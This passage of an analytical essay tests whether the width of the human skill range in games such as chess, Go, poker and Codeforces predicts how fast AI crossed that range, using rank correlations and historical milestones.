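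The Lab's data ended with GPT-5, which it placed at 2.81. The best models would have to gain another 1.72 units to reach the top performer by October 2027. Epoch AI has since published scores for newer models on a rescaled version of the index, where GPT-5 scores 150, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) 156.3. The gains by April were modest, since GPT-5's margin of error extends up to 156.3. Because the scale has changed, these scores can't be compared directly with the Lab's line for top performers.

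In programming contests, which also consist of closed technical problems, AI passed the top performers in July 2026, fifteen months before the projected date.

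## Does the width of the range predict how fast AI crossed it?

On the evidence so far, the width of the human range barely predicts how fast AI crossed it. In the seven games with usable records, AI did not take longest to cross the range in the games where people differ most in skill.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the width of the human range predicts how fast AI crosses it. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists pages on crossing times for chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, but doesn't compare those times with widths. Duersch and colleagues measured widths but did not study AI. The table below combines widths with crossing times, which are in years.

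| Game | Width (chess = 1) | Crossing time | Median-to-champion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 49 (or 40) | 33 to 39 |
| Go | 1.6 | 30 to 49 | about 11 |
| Draughts | 0.6 to 0.9 | 33 to 38 | 15 to 32 |
| Backgammon | 0.14 | about 20 (12 to 30) | 3 to 13 |
| Poker (two players) | 0.13 | 32 to 34 | 18 to 20 |
| StarCraft | about 2.2 | about 21 so far | unknown |
| Codeforces | about 1.4 | more than 4 | 2 to 4½ |

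For Go, backgammon and poker, the width column compares standard deviations that Duersch and colleagues computed by a single method. The order of the games was the same when they instead predicted each result from the player's average past score. Their data don't include Codeforces or StarCraft II, so for those games the column compares the spread of the game's own ratings with the 280 points of FIDE's list. For StarCraft II, the ratings of AlphaStar's test versions show a gap of 2,350 MMR, or about 1,175 Elo points, between the 84th and 99.8th percentiles of the ladder. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 620 Elo points. The draughts figures are Robertie's and Mérő's counts of class steps, divided by their counts for chess. These methods don't measure quite the same thing, so only the order of the games is fairly reliable.

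Most of the times come from the records of when programs entered and left the human range. Those records had no good starting dates for backgammon and poker, but rough estimates are possible. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, wrote that backgammon took about two decades and chess took four, though the dates for backgammon allow a wider range. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, says a backgammon program called BKG had some success between 1970 and 1980, and TD-Gammon came close to the best players in 1992. Snowie and GNU Backgammon, which improved on TD-Gammon's method, became superhuman in the late 1990s or early 2000s, according to *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022).

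*AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts its account of poker with ORAC, a program Michael Caro had running by 1983. ORAC reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private tests but mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker, so it was probably better than a first-time player. In 1997 the University of Alberta's Loki played "better than average" in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of bets. Alberta's Cepheus became unbeatable at limit hold'em in 2015, and Libratus beat professionals at the no-limit version in 2017. The dates don't all refer to quite the same game, since Loki played against several opponents at once and Cepheus against one.

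### What seven games can show

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same things. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n games, and d the difference between a game's places in the two orderings, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

From narrowest to widest range, the order is poker, backgammon, draughts, chess, Codeforces, Go, StarCraft. From fastest to slowest AI crossing, the order is Codeforces, backgammon, StarCraft, poker, draughts, Go, chess, using the middle of Go's range. The squared differences in rank add up to 54, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 324/336, or 0.04.

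That is almost no correlation, but seven data points can't show much. If width and time were unrelated, a correlation of 0.79 or more, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in twenty, so only a very strong correlation would have been good evidence of a link. Varying the dates within the bounds in the table gives correlations from −0.5 to 0.1, and the median-to-champion times give −0.2 for the six games that have them. No program has finished the crossing in StarCraft, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.26. With so little data, a real but moderate link between width and time could easily go undetected.

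Leaving out Codeforces as well raises the correlation sharply, to 0.8 for the five older games. Robertie's class steps and the Heidelberg standard deviations give almost the same figure. A random ordering of five games would produce a correlation at least that high one time in 15, and dropping inconvenient points from a list of seven can easily mislead. Still, programmers began work on all five older games between the 1950s and the early 1980s, and it's plausible that width matters more among games of the same era.

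### Chess against Go

Chess and Go have the best evidence on width, and every method finds that Go's range is wider, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. If Go programs had gained rating at the same rate as chess programs, about 42 points a year, they would have taken about 76 years to cover the 3,210 Elo-type points from a beginner to the best professional. Based on Robertie's count of class steps, they would have taken 140 years. Go programs actually took 30 to 49 years by Grace's dates, which is no longer than chess programs took and possibly much less.

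Go programs must therefore have gained between 66 and 107 points a year, 1.5 to 2.5 times the pace of chess programs. They started later, on faster computers, and much of their progress came from two changes of method. Early Go programs copied the chess approach of looking ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, which worked badly because nobody could write a good formula for territory. Plaat says the programs were stuck at mid-amateur level for quite some time. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with random sampling and made programs much stronger. *Student of Games* (2021) reports that the best programs of this kind, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached 6 dan amateur. That is 35 of the 39 stones between a beginner and the best professional, but only about two thirds of the distance in Elo-type points.

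AlphaGo covered the last third of the range by combining the search with neural networks. Plaat recalls that specialists had thought a program of professional strength was still a decade or more away. Extrapolating the past rate of progress across the remaining range would have given a similar estimate.

### Did the narrow games go quickly?

If time were proportional to the Heidelberg widths, programs would have crossed the human range in backgammon and poker in about seven years each. Backgammon took perhaps 20 years and poker at least 32. Programs crossed the range faster in backgammon than in chess, as the widths would suggest, but not nearly seven times faster, and in poker they were hardly faster than in chess.

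Part of the mismatch arises because short matches compress the ratings without making a strong program any easier to write. Robertie's table, which allows for match length, gives backgammon and poker 8 class steps each, against 14 for chess. The predicted time is then 28 years for each game, which is within the bounds for backgammon and not far below the figure for poker. The table's prediction for Go is badly wrong, though, so using it only shifts the error to another game.

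### Width divided by what?

Width alone was unlikely to predict how long AI took to cross the range, because the time also depends on how many rating points AI gained per year, and that rate varies far more between games than the width does. On Codeforces, AI covered the 2,649 points between the median contestant and the best one in 1.8 to 4.4 years, depending on whether one starts from a general-purpose model or from AlphaCode. That is 600 to 1,450 points a year, or 14 to 35 times the rate in chess. The widths of chess, Go and Codeforces in the table differ by a factor of less than two.

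The same models can cross the human range faster in one skill than in another. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores models and nine tiers of people both overall and on separate abilities. On fluid intelligence (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems), AI has probably passed the average person, but human experts still lead. If the trend stays linear, AI will pass the top tiers in 2027 and 2028. These dates are uncertain, because four of the ten runs of the statistical model settled on a second solution that moves them by months or years. But both dates are later than 2025, when models passed domain experts on technical questions.

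### What else might predict the time?

The year work began on a game predicts how long AI took to cross the human range much better than the width of the range does. In order of their first programs, the games are draughts, chess, Go, backgammon, poker, StarCraft and Codeforces, and the earlier ones tended to take longer to cross. The rank correlation between starting year and crossing time is −0.79. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shows the same pattern outside games, with models going from poor results to better than human experts within a short time on some recent benchmarks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates beginner level on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling test, to 2013 and half the human error rate to 2017.

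However, some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. The years in which programs entered the human range span roughly seven decades, while the years in which they left it span little more than three, so an early entry almost guarantees a long crossing. The pattern still suggests that general advances, above all faster computers, took programs past the best humans in many games within the same few decades, regardless of when people had started working on them.

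Width is more useful for predicting the order in which AI overtook the best humans at each game than for predicting how fast it crossed the human range. AI did so first in draughts and backgammon, then in chess, then in poker and Go within a few months of each other, and then in programming contests. It has not yet done so in StarCraft. The correlation between width and that order is about 0.7, and poker is the main exception. With only seven games, trying enough orderings will produce one that seems to fit, so the relationship needs to be tested on new games.

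The number of possible positions in a game predicts the order in which AI passed the best humans about as well as the width of the human skill range does. Plaat gives 10^20 for backgammon, 10^28 for Othello, 10^71 for shogi and 10^170 for Go, and the usual figure for chess is around 10^46. Programs passed the best humans roughly in order of size, with StarCraft, at a conservative 10^1685, last. But size is a poor predictor of how long AI took to cross the human range, since Go has far more positions than chess and did not take longer.

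**Effort and money.** Draughts shows how much effort can matter. Jonathan Schaeffer began writing Chinook in 1989, the program came second to Tinsley at the 1990 US championship, and by 1994 it was drawing with him. Chinook reached the top after five years of serious work, following decades in which few people had tried to write such a program. In Othello, a single programmer, Michael Buro, wrote Logistello, which beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997. Chess took more effort and money. Feng-hsiung Hsu started on the machine that became Deep Blue as a student in 1985, and needed twelve years and IBM's backing to beat Kasparov.

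Effort is probably the strongest alternative to width as an explanation for AI's speed, and the hardest to test, because nobody has counted the person-years or money that went into each game. Early effort was small even in chess. According to Schaeffer's history for ChessBase, the first US computer chess championship, in 1970, had six entrants. A team of students won, and one of the losing programs was a spare-time project. The best evidence that effort matters may be that language models went from the bottom to the top of Codeforces while staying mediocre at chess, which companies have little reason to train them on.

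A program that can play against itself can gather far more experience than any person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) estimates that AlphaGo played about a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 games in Lee Sedol's lifetime. This helps explain why AI mastered backgammon early. TD-Gammon started from random play with a small neural network, reached an intermediate human level by self-play alone, and became world-class once Tesauro added expert knowledge and a simple search.

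But self-play was available in all the board games from the start, and Samuel was already using it in draughts, so it can't explain why draughts took 38 years and backgammon about 20. Computers had to become fast enough, and learning methods good enough, to turn millions of practice games into skill. Once those conditions hold, easy access to practice games is a better predictor of how quickly a single program improves, as AlphaZero did in hours.

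Poker's rating spread is nearly identical to backgammon's, but AI took at least as long to cross it, and probably longer. Hidden cards are the obvious difference. A poker program can't look ahead from a known position as a chess program can, and if it always bets the same way with the same cards, its opponents will learn to read it. From 2007, Alberta's programs used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays an enormous number of hands, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts towards the ones that would have done better. Cepheus and Libratus both used improved versions, so AI passed the best human players about ten years after researchers adopted the right method.

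StarCraft also hides information, and it is the only game on the list in which AI hasn't finished crossing the range of human skill. Dota 2 is a counterexample to the idea that hidden information slows AI. It hides much of the map, yet OpenAI Five beat the world champions within six years of the game's release, though under restricted rules and with a great deal of computing power.

### The test within chess

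Width should predict crossing time better within a single game, because the same people use the same methods and the rate of progress should vary less. Chess has enough milestones to test this. MacHack, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, played its first tournaments in 1967 and had a US rating of 1523, by Greenblatt's recollection. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, credits Belle and Cray Blitz with the first ratings above 2200, in the early 1980s, and Hans Berliner's HiTech with the first above 2400, in 1988. Together with AI Impacts' end points, these milestones split the human range into four stretches. The last column shows how long each would have taken at the average pace of 43 points a year.

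| Stretch | Points | Years taken | Years at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1523 (1957–1967) | 723 | 10 | 17 |
| 1523 to 2200 (1967–1983) | 677 | 16 | 16 |
| 2200 to 2400 (1983–1988) | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| 2400 to 2902 (1988–2006) | 502 | 18 | 12 |

The fit is decent. The two middle stretches match almost exactly, and the others are off by a factor of about 1.6, which is small compared with the differences between games. The pace slowed towards the top, from 72 points a year in the first stretch to 28 in the last. Some of that slowdown may come from the ratings themselves, because the early ones are American, the last is from the Swedish list of computers, and the starting figure of 800 is a rough estimate.

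Regan's estimates provide a check that doesn't rely on game results, because he based them on the quality of the moves, as judged by the engine Rybka 3. By this measure, the program Chess 4.7 played at 2120 in its 1978 match against the International Master David Levy, and Deep Blue played at 2850 against Kasparov in 1997, a gain of 38 points a year. The margins of error are wide (490 points either way for the first rating and 190 for the second), so the true pace could be anywhere from about 11 to 66 points a year.

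Progress was much less even over shorter periods. Monty Newborn, who helped organise the early computer championships, recalled that iterative deepening took programs from weak class A to almost master in a year or two. This technique searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and uses each pass to decide which moves to examine first in the next. Class A starts at 1800 and master at 2200, so programs made several years' worth of average progress in that time. Such jumps seem to have become rarer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that ratings on the Swedish list rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The only notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of ordinary progress and came when the list added a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, and switched to faster computers at the same time.

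The steady progress is easier to see in hindsight. Around 1990, Berliner's group played its own programs against each other and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group projected that Deep Thought's successor would reach 3400. Deep Blue's strength ended up between the two forecasts.

The width of the range also failed to predict AI's speed in Go. At the average pace, the last third of the range, about 1,030 Elo-type points, should have taken at least ten years, but AlphaGo covered most of it between 2015 and 2017. Language models look more like chess so far. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, the step from average human to skilled generalist is as wide as the step from skilled generalist to domain expert, and the best models took 14 months to cross the first and 15 to cross the second. The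 Lab's date for passing the top performers can't serve as a third test, because the Lab calculated it by assuming that this steady pace continues.

### Narrow range or wide range?

The narrow-range view predicts that AI should pass from mediocre to brilliant almost at once, but in the older games it didn't. In 2017 *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* could fairly say that computers had taken decades to cross this range "in field after field". On Codeforces, AI has since climbed from median to best in under five years. That is as fast as the narrow-range view predicted, but a narrow range can't be the reason, because the range on Codeforces is wider than in chess.

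The wide-range view did well on the old games. It makes two claims. The ratings support the first, that people differ a lot in skill. The second is that AI will therefore be slow to cross the range, and will take longer in games where the range is wider. The comparison of chess with Go counts against this second claim, and Codeforces counts against it more strongly. AI Impacts had itself warned that the variation among humans is very little evidence about the likely pace of AI. Of the three expectations set out earlier, this expectation has held up best, but it was also the least demanding, and a correlation near zero among seven games supports it only weakly.

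Forecasters need to know how fast AI will improve, and the history of games may be a poor guide to that for general AI. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* measures how long whole fields took to cross the human range, so it leaves out AlphaZero's few hours of training, but it allows that such leaps may matter more for predicting how quickly transformative systems will cross it. In 2015 Grace gave a reason why general AI might be quicker than chess programs, which gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Grace's very rough calculation, based on the correlation between brain size and intelligence, gave about 300 points for each doubling of a human brain. The 2,082 points from a chess beginner to Carlsen's peak would take about 35 doublings at 60 points each, or about seven at 300.
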